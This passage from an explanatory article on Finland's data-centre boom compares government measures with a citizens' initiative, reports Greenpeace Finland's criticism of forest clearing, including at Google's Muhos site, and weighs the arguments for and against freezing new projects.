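| Secure electricity supply | Priority rules and support for new power plants | Partly, if they become law |
| No rise in electricity prices | Measures to limit the rise | Partly |

The government's measures come slightly closer to meeting the demands of the citizens' initiative. The higher electricity tax makes data centres pay more, as the initiative wants, but the money goes to the state, with none set aside for local communities or nature. The priority rules could also become conditions for connecting to the grid.

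Greenpeace Finland has got less of what it wants from the government. On 19 November it published *Datakeskukset kuormittavat luontoa ja ilmastoa*, which lists ways to limit the harm that data centres do to nature and the climate. It argues that the boom is speeding up the loss of nature and carbon sinks. It also accuses Google of felling areas at Muhos, after the authority had said the work needed an assessment, that were important for biodiversity and that loggers had at first spared. The government's measures deal almost entirely with electricity and ownership. None would protect forests, and steering data centres north could put more forest at risk.

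### Should Finland freeze new projects?

The best argument for a freeze is that the projects are moving faster than the rules. If the grid bill lapses in April, a new government will have to start again, and a new law could easily take until 2028. In the meantime, companies will sign more connection agreements and clear more land. A later law can't restore a felled forest, and taking back contracted grid capacity would be difficult and expensive. A pause of a year or two is short compared with the decades a data centre may run. If Yrttiaho is right about a bubble, a pause could also save Finland from building some unnecessary power lines.

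The best argument against a freeze is that the projects that will decide electricity use in 2030 already have building permits. A freeze that exempted them would miss the main problem, while stopping them would be very costly, putting thousands of builders out of work and leading to claims for compensation. A freeze would also treat a small centre that heats a town the same way as one that replaces hundreds of hectares of forest. Some of the demand would move to Sweden or Norway, whose electricity markets are linked to Finland's, so Finnish prices might fall less than the protesters hope. Some municipal leaders Saksi interviewed warned that sudden regulation would damage the trust of companies and municipalities.

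A narrower pause looks easier to justify. Parliament could stop network companies from signing new agreements with very large data centres until the priority rules are in force, and leave existing projects alone. This would protect the grid's remaining capacity without breaking any contracts, but it would do little for forests unless it also covered new zoning on natural land.

Even this would need a law, because network companies have a duty to connect customers. Parliament would have to pass it in the few weeks before the election, when it is also supposed to pass the grid bill. A temporary halt would need a much shorter law, but if MPs can find the time and the votes for it, they could probably pass the permanent rules instead.
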